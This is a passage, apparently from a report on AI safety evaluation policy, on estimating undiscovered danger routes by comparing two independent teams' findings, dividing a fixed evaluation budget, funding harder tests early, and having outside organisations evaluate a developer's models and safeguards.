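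The case for broad testing is stronger if many dangers remain undiscovered, and evaluators can estimate how many there are. Ecologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. Evaluators could likewise ask two teams to search for routes to harm without consulting each other. If the first team finds a routes, the second finds b, and m routes appear on both lists, the estimated total is

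a × b / m.

Suppose one team finds 12 routes and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 20, and the teams have found 16 of them, so about 4 remain. If they had only 2 in common, the estimated total would be 60 and about 40 would remain. The method probably underestimates the total, because teams with similar training will find the same obvious routes and overlook the same obscure ones. It also counts all routes equally, though one missing route could matter more than all the others. Still, a small overlap would be a strong sign that a company should search more widely.

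#### Dividing a fixed budget

The table shows one way evaluators could divide their money among four uses. The shares are a judgement, chosen to give the most money to known dangers and some to every use.

| Use | Starting share | Reason to increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of levels that a model may recently have reached | 40% | A major decision is close and the evidence is still mixed |
| Tests of safeguards | 25% | The model has almost certainly passed a threshold |
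| Open-ended search for new dangers | 20% | Separate teams find very different dangers |
| Harder tests for levels not yet reached | 15% | The best model is close to the maximum score on existing tests |

Evaluators should spend the first share on the test that adds the most value per dollar. Suppose $2 million would reduce misses from 30% to 10% at any one level in the earlier example. That improvement is worth $260 million at the middle level, about $40 million at the higher level and nothing at the lower level, so the middle level comes first. If the developer refuses to install safeguards without proof, the same improvement is worth about $780 million at the lower level, $560 million at the middle level and $40 million at the higher level, so the lower level would come first.

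Harder tests need funding early because they take a long time to build. If evaluators wait until models saturate the old tests, they will have no tests that can measure the next generation. Funding tests for higher capability levels also allows time to design safeguards, which OpenAI lacked when Astra approached the Critical level.

Outside groups should probably control at least some of the funding for open-ended searches for dangers. A company has a commercial reason to cut work that mainly finds new problems, and its staff may share blind spots. In November 2026, four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, began evaluating OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If two of them searched for dangers separately and then compared their lists, the overlap would give an early estimate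 of how much the company's own tests miss.
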